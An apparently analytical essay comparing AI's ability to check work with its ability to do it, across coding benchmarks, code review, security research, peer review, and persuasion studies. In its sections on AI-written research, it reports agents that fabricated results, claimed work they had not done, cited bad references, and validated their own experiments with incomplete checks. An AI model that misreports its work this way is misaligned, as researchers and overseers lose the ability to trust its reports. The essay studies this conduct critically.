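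In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, gives Claude Opus 5.5 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero and one that meets them all can still lose points for style. So at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have met every essential criterion, and probably more did. Lu and colleagues report no scores for human contributors, so the benchmark can't show whether AI has reached human level.

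Merged changes can also need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the rest.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged AI changes that were meant to make programs faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that the old, slow code also passed, so a maintainer could not tell from them whether the new code was faster.

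### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes for 27 problems. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. OpenAI found far more faulty tests in the same benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

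In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests requires a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One problem's description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check the fixes for three bugs.

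The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, where faulty tests were most likely. METR's sample was also small enough that it could easily have come from a benchmark with a true rate of 15%. If maintainers would have merged more of the changes that failed the tests, the real difference between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

Human experts had already screened these tests in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500. The later audit examined only 138 of those 500 but found at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500.

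Faulty tests can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. The agents and researcher labelled 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the same 286 tasks and labelled 249 as broken.

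The agents did worst at noticing tests that checked too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* had a similar weakness, overlooking missing answers far more often than wrong ones. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed, and people took part on both sides, so this is not a clean comparison of AI with humans. The results still suggest that AI can do much of an expensive job on which human experts had made many mistakes.

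AI is less dependable at writing tests for its own code. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) analyzed 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files on GitHub. In 80.2% of them, the test code had weak explicit checks of the result or none, so a project can gain many test files without much protection against bugs.

### Finding bugs by reading

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI reviewers raise the same problems as human reviewers. To build the benchmark, c-CRAB, the researchers took comments that people had made on real pull requests and used AI to turn each suitable one into a test that fails on the original code and passes once somebody fixes the problem. For example, a reviewer noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash if it received the list `[1]`. The test gives the function that list and requires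 it to return `False`.

An AI reviewer then comments on the original code, and a separate coding agent revises the code to follow those comments. If the revised code passes the test, the reviewer gets credit for raising the problem. There are 234 tests for 184 pull requests. Only 42 run the code to check its behavior, while the other 192 inspect its text or structure.

| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavior tests passed | Structure tests passed | All tests passed |
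|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four passed 41.5% of the tests. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because their own comments defined the tests.

An AI reviewer could score low here and still be as good as a person. Suppose a change has ten equally noticeable faults, and two equally good reviewers each notice three of them at random. If the first reviewer's list is the answer key, the second will score 30% on average, about the same as Claude Code. Some real faults are easier to notice than others, so two people would probably overlap more than this, but c-CRAB includes no second human reviewer to show how much.

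The structure tests can also reject a reviewer that found the right problem. In one pull request, a database field could hold only 200 characters, and the human reviewer wanted a field type with no limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit, but it got no credit because it suggested raising the limit or documenting it.

Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the AI reviewers' comments by hand and judged 77 (84%) useful, so most of the comments that earned no credit were probably useful too. But they counted suggestions for improvement as useful along with reports of real faults, and their sample came from only six pull requests. If 84% of comments are useful, a tool that makes seven comments on each change will make about one useless comment each time, which c-CRAB does not penalize.

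The AI reviewers were best at catching incorrect behavior and unusual inputs that cause problems. They were weakest on documentation and design. On maintainability, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. Many of these concerns depend on each project's own conventions. In one case, a reviewer asked for the code to detect Google's Colab service the same way the rest of the project did, which an outsider could not have known to ask for from the change alone.

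### Changes that only AI reviewed

GitHub records suggest that AI reviews are less effective than human ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared AI-written changes that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 changes whose comments all came from automated reviewers, and 68.4% of the 1,176 whose comments all came from people.

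This is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews. People may choose to comment on changes they already want, and a change that interests nobody may get only an automatic review before somebody closes it. A lower merge rate could even be a good sign if the AI reviewers exposed more bad changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 717 AI-written changes, found that merge outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the way the project works.

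Chowdhury and Ferdous blame noisy comments. They examined the 98 changes that only automated reviewers had commented on and that projects closed without merging. In 59 of them, fewer than about a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. The researchers did not do the same count for merged changes, so they can't tell whether noise led to rejection. A keyword count can also miss a good comment that uses other words.

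### Reviewing instructions for AI agents

Many projects now keep files listing commands and rules for AI coding agents. No test can show whether such a rule is necessary or out of date. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about these files in 446 pull requests. They then gave three AI agents access to the whole project and asked them to review the same changes.

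Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 1.3% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 3.2%, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, raised 3.9%. Together, the three raised only 6.9%. Two people judged the matches, and they counted one only if they found a passage in the AI's review that raised the same concern.

As with c-CRAB, the agents got no credit for valid concerns that people had not raised. This problem is probably worse here, because about a third of the human concerns were about something missing from a file. So many things can be missing from a file that two human reviewers might rarely name the same one.

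That can't explain every miss. In 38 cases, people had pointed out that a file mentioned something that did not exist, such as a folder or command. The agents could have checked whether it existed, but none caught any of these cases. In one, OpenCode praised the folder structure described in a file even though the file referred to a nonexistent folder. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent may load the file as its own instructions and follow the rules it is supposed to question.

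The agents also almost never commented on whether a rule was worth having. People called 146 rules trivial or of little value, but only one agent raised one of these concerns. Yang and colleagues stress that similar tools do much better on ordinary code, and cite a benchmark on which the strongest tools scored 73% to 77%.

### Finding and exploiting security flaws

Looking for a security flaw is a form of checking, while turning it into a working attack is a form of doing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the evidence on how well Claude Mythos Preview does both. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations in April 2026 so they could secure their software.

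The model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Progress has continued since, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a newer test of this ability.

Epoch AI found it harder to say how much better the model was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, according to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

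But these organizations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The software library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools.

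Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clearer improvement was a lower rate of false alarms. The rate fell partly because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw can confirm that the flaw is real. Getting better at exploiting flaws therefore made the model better at checking them, whereas Wei's verifier's law describes an effect in the other direction, from checking to doing.

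### The order for each check

Machines could run tests decades before AI could write useful programs, just as they could check formal proofs before AI could find them. Deciding what the tests should require is a separate skill, and AI seems to have learned it later than coding. Agents were already writing many code changes when most of their test code checked little or nothing. AI has since come close to experienced engineers at spotting faulty tests in a benchmark, at least when a researcher makes the final decision.

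For ordinary bugs, nobody yet knows whether AI reached human level first at writing code or at reviewing it. The best models write better code than published researchers on some well-measured tasks. There is no equally strong evidence on whether AI reviewers are better or worse than a specific group of human reviewers, because c-CRAB compares them with an answer key that no second person has tried to match. Testing a few experienced maintainers on the same pull requests would provide much of the missing evidence.

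Checking probably came first in security. Models were already good at finding flaws when they could rarely turn one into a serious attack, and by spring 2026 Mozilla was comparing the best models with elite researchers. This compares finding flaws with exploiting them, but defenders would also like to know whether AI is as good at writing code without such flaws as it is at finding them. Epoch AI's review does not measure that.

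Of the checks on software, AI is furthest behind at judging whether a change belongs in a project. AI learned to write working code before it could reliably write code that maintainers would merge, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes in design and project conventions that AI authors make. More capable models may infer more of these conventions from a project's history. Maintainers can also write them down, as they did for FrontierCode, but that took them more than 40 hours per task.

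## How AI reviewers of research compare with scientists

Nobody can write a test that separates good research papers from bad ones. A paper's equations can all be right and its programs can all run even if the experiment doesn't support the conclusion or another team published the same finding years earlier. So journals and conferences ask other scientists to review a paper before accepting it. Reviewers look for errors and judge whether the work is new and important, but few have time to compare the reported results with the code and data behind them.

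### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organizers gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Producing all the reviews took less than a day, and each cost less than $1.

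The system assessed, in turn, a paper's framing of its problem, presentation, evaluation of its method, technical correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The reviews were labeled as AI-written, gave no scores or recommendations, and supplemented the usual human reviews.

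To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. The system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on flaws in correctness (76%) and worst on flaws in significance (45%). The stage that dealt with significance had caught 53% of those flaws, so the system dropped some when it compiled the final review. No human reviewers took the same test, so these figures can't be used to compare the system with scientists.

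Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. They rated the reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria, and AI reviews averaged higher than human reviews on six. The AI reviews' largest leads were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

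A preference survey can't show that AI reviews are more accurate. Respondents may credit a review with finding an error without checking that the error is real, and they can't report an error that every reviewer missed. They also knew which reviews were AI-written, and they chose whether to respond. Authors had more reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores that could get a paper rejected. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which may have pulled the human average down. This can't fully explain the AI reviews' higher ratings, because the authors' ratings alone also favored the AI reviews. Only 13.8% of committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of the paper.

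### Judging each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews into individual criticisms and had experts judge each one. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also open each paper's supplementary files and code.

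The experts decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for significance, and backed by enough evidence.

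| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms | Top mark on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong almost twice as often as the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. The limit may have helped the AI, because a reviewer with only five comments will leave out typos, which score low on significance, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The experts gave top marks to about twice as many criticisms from the best human reviewers as from GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). The journals published all 82 papers,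 so the study can't show how well AI or human reviewers would have screened out bad ones.

Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the physicists keep such details inside CERN, their laboratory, and that nobody expects a paper to include them. Others came from losing track of a long document. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper contains an equation for that correction.

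The AI reviewers read code more diligently than people. GPT-5.2 noticed that one paper's equations and algorithm seemed to describe different calculations, and used the code to explain why the difference mattered. The expert was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

### AI reviewers repeat one another

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice different things from the first. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether both made the same point about the same part of the paper. After correcting for GPT-5.4's error rate, they found that the criticisms matched in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

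This sevenfold difference is partly due to the length of the reviews. Suppose two reviewers share a quarter of their points. If each makes four criticisms, they have one match among 16 pairs, or 6%. If each makes eight, they have two matches among 64 pairs, or 3%. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, so length explains a factor of about two, and the rest is real repetition.

The study also compares AI reviewers with a second human reviewer, which c-CRAB did not do for code reviews. On average, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. An AI that misses three-quarters of a scientist's criticisms may therefore be doing no worse than another scientist would. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3% of the human criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the experts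 judged 82% of those correct. An editor would gain a lot by adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, but less by adding a second or third.

### Planted errors and false alarms

Judging a reviewer's criticisms doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

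The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. The models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* were also weak at noticing omissions.

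Pooling the systems looks better than it is, because Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. All the systems together made about 3,600, or 360 per paper, and a reader would have to check them all to find the 93 that matched planted errors. The score of 71 also depends on how hard the errors were to find. The models easily caught the first batch of errors, so Litvak replaced it with a subtler one.

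In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, then had AI systems review both the altered and original versions. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives. Language models made many of the judgments behind these results, and the researchers compared the process with a human's judgment on only one paper.

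Results depended heavily on the model. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Tools helped with errors that are hard to catch by reading alone. With longer instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics without tools and 91% when it could run code. An AI reviewer that always fetched the cited papers caught 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%.

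Neither test included human reviewers. A survey, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites two trials in which people did poorly at similar tasks. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The best AI systems catch more than twice that share of planted errors, but the errors and papers were different. Giving Litvak's ten papers to a few dozen psychologists would allow a direct comparison at fairly low cost.

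False alarms do the least harm when the reader can quickly dismiss them, as an author usually can. Google has tried an AI checker for authors to use before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. The checker caught critical errors, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026).

### Accepting and rejecting whole papers

Yamada, Lange and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with the accept-or-reject decisions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Its balanced accuracy on papers from 2025 was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in the NeurIPS committee experiment that Leike cited.

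The AI and the humans scored equally but tended to make opposite errors. The AI accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans. It rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for humans.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 submissions deserve to be accepted. At those rates, the AI would accept 249 deserving papers and 364 undeserving ones, while the human committee would accept 144 deserving papers and 119 undeserving ones. The AI would reject fewer deserving papers, but most of the papers it accepted would be undeserving.

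### Papers written by AI

Yamada and colleagues also built the AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. They picked three of its most promising papers by hand and submitted them to an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the organizers' consent. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

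Workshop reviewers may spend only a few hours on a paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who had already spent months on the same question as the paper they graded. The researchers took the questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model was trained to handle. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 model budget. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper.

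Both graders rejected the AI's work, giving it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did almost all the engineering unaided, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested their best ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up on those ideas within ten hours and wrote up weak negative results. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

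The agents also had an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. Over many rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, including that the data was hand-picked, but it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that AI is better at judging research than at doing it. They also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

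### Reading the paper and opening the files

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't detect an invented number that fits the rest of the paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how much this matters. Their system, ResearchArena, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI tool, scored the manuscripts from 0 to 10. Three AI agents then rescored the papers with access to the code and logs.

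Two of the researchers also inspected each paper and its files by hand. The last two columns give the share of papers in which they found claims that contradicted the files and the share with fabricated or faulty references.

| Author | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Contradicted its files | Bad references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ICLR submissions | 5.42 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
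| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers were as good as the average human submission when judged on the manuscript alone, but nearly a third of them contradicted their own files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Codex was the most honest of the three agents, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset.

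The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the contradictions. The second set of reviewers used different models and instructions, which alone could have lowered the scores. Human papers did not go through the same inspection, and some would surely have lost points too. The Stanford reviewer was also a poor judge of manuscripts. It would have accepted 76% of the human papers that ICLR accepted, but also 52% of those ICLR rejected.

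### Open problems set by scientists

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but most sciences have no proof checker to confirm an answer. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, with no time limit.

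GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper, with its code and logs, against the conditions. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The judge found 114 untrustworthy, most often because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't.

A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate files or records. No scientists attempted the same tasks under the same rules, so nobody knows how many human papers would pass. The newest models also did far better than the rest. GPT-6 Astra's papers met 84% of the conditions on the research itself, and 11 of its 15 passed every honesty check, although GPT-6 Astra graded them itself. Even so, 83 of the 135 papers missed research targets that the scientists had set.

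To check the judge, Lee and colleagues had scientists read AI-written papers on the scientists' own problems without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal, but no paper passed, so the comparison barely tested whether the judge could recognize a success. Where the conditions covered the point at issue, the judge agreed with about 80% of the scientists' criticisms of major weaknesses and 69% of their comments on scientific quality and impact.

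One disagreement shows that the judge had difficulty assessing whether a paper's comparisons supported its argument. An expert complained that the paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The judge had rated the discussion as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others.

The researchers examined 64 of the runs by hand and found that in 58, the agent had accepted its own work based on inadequate checks. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had run, but gave it an incomplete list of them. The program reported that 41 of 41 were finished, although four planned experiments had never started.

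### Why agreement among AI judges is not accuracy

Researchers who can't afford experts sometimes use several AI judges and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) used three models to score 75 AI-written papers. Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which the paper presents as validation of the method. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.32. GPT-5.4 could be a bad judge, or Gemini and Claude could share a bias, perhaps toward polished writing. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, and the study doesn't compare any of the scores with a scientist's.

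Agreement among judges is good evidence only when they make different mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two independent judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. If all the judges read only the manuscript, a convincing fabrication will fool them all.

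An AI judge can also be consistent only because it rejects every paper. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade 52 papers four times each. When asked whether a paper was both trustworthy and complete, it answered no every time.

### Errors, results and importance

AI learned to spot errors about as well as working scientists before it learned to write papers to their standard. In the *Nature* study, the experts rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 49% of their assessments, and at least as good as the worst in 73%. Much newer models still failed to meet the conditions that scientists set for follow-up papers. Reviewers and authors are similar comparison groups, since the scientists who review papers are mostly the ones who write them. AI was still worse than the best reviewers at avoiding false criticisms, so it learned to check papers before it learned to write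 them only by the standard of an ordinary reviewer.

It is less clear whether AI first learned to do the work or to check it when the task is reproducing results. Doing the work means running the experiments, and checking it means confirming that the reported numbers follow from the code and data. By mid-2026, agents could run hundreds of experiments, though they often misreported them. They may already check other people's numbers as well as human auditors do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human audit. Agents seem to have gained the two abilities at about the same time, but a single audit is weak evidence for this.

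AI has not clearly reached human level at producing novel, important research or at judging whether research is novel and important. The agents in the case studies began with ideas much like the original authors' but did not turn them into original findings. AI reviewers drew the most complaints, and agreed least with experts, when judging a paper's importance. The high significance scores in the *Nature* study don't contradict this, because the experts were rating how much a criticism mattered to the paper, not how well the reviewer judged the paper's importance to its field.

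Matching human performance is also a weak standard for judging importance, because experts often disagree. Pairs of experts in the *Nature* study gave a criticism the same significance rating only 60% of the time, and in the NeurIPS experiments each committee rejected about half the papers that the other had accepted. An AI could therefore agree with scientists as often as they agree with one another and still judge poorly which research is worth doing.

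## How well AI persuades people and judges persuasion

A researcher can find out in minutes whether an argument changed someone's mind, by asking their opinion before and after they read it, while it can take years to find out whether a piece of research was important. Checking an argument can mean predicting how many people it will persuade, as a campaign manager does with a draft speech, or checking whether its claims are true and its conclusion follows from them, as a fact-checker does.

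In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive than people whether its answer was right or wrong, so a high score for persuasiveness is little evidence that an argument is sound.

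### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest comparison of AI with expert persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

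The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

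All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. They had practised against the AI, seen how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The 6.0 comes from the first experiment alone, while the table pools three.) The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

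When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made fewer fact-checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

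AI seems to be as persuasive per message as the best debaters, and to beat them by saying much more in the same conversation. The chat program may have exaggerated this advantage, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. But an AI in ordinary use doesn't need to slow down to human speed.

In the fourth experiment, people talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

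Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. The results come from paid volunteers chatting with strangers by text, so they may not apply to a doctor advising a patient or a candidate speaking to a voter at the door.

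### Why an earlier review found no difference

Six months earlier, however, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. To average results from different scales, it divided each difference in persuasiveness by the standard deviation of people's responses. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

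The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models were older, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used a single written message, which gave AI less opportunity to persuade because it can't answer objections or make dozens of claims in one short message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of format directly and found that GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4o 41% more. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. The 2026 experiments on policy used conversation, newer models and the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, so AI had three advantages that it lacked in many of the earlier comparisons.

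The results behind the 0.02 average also vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of this variation reflects real differences between studies, so AI was probably better than people in some settings and worse in others.

### Automated scores for persuasiveness

Testing persuasion on thousands of people is expensive, and testing manipulation on them can be unethical, so developers use automated tests. In these, a second model often plays the audience or acts as judge. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models to see whether the tests ranked the models in the same order.

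The models' rankings mostly didn't agree. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.25 across the eight tests that gave reliable results, and 0.00 among the five most advanced models. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

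One reason is that the scores mix ability with willingness. In one test, a model has to write a paragraph supporting a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly because it corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false statement, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A developer would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the low score that the model was bad at misleading people.

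Refusals explain only part of the disagreement, since leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation only to 0.34. The type of task also seemed to matter. Five tests of honest persuasion agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, while three tests of manipulation hardly agreed, at 0.03. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because there were so few tests.

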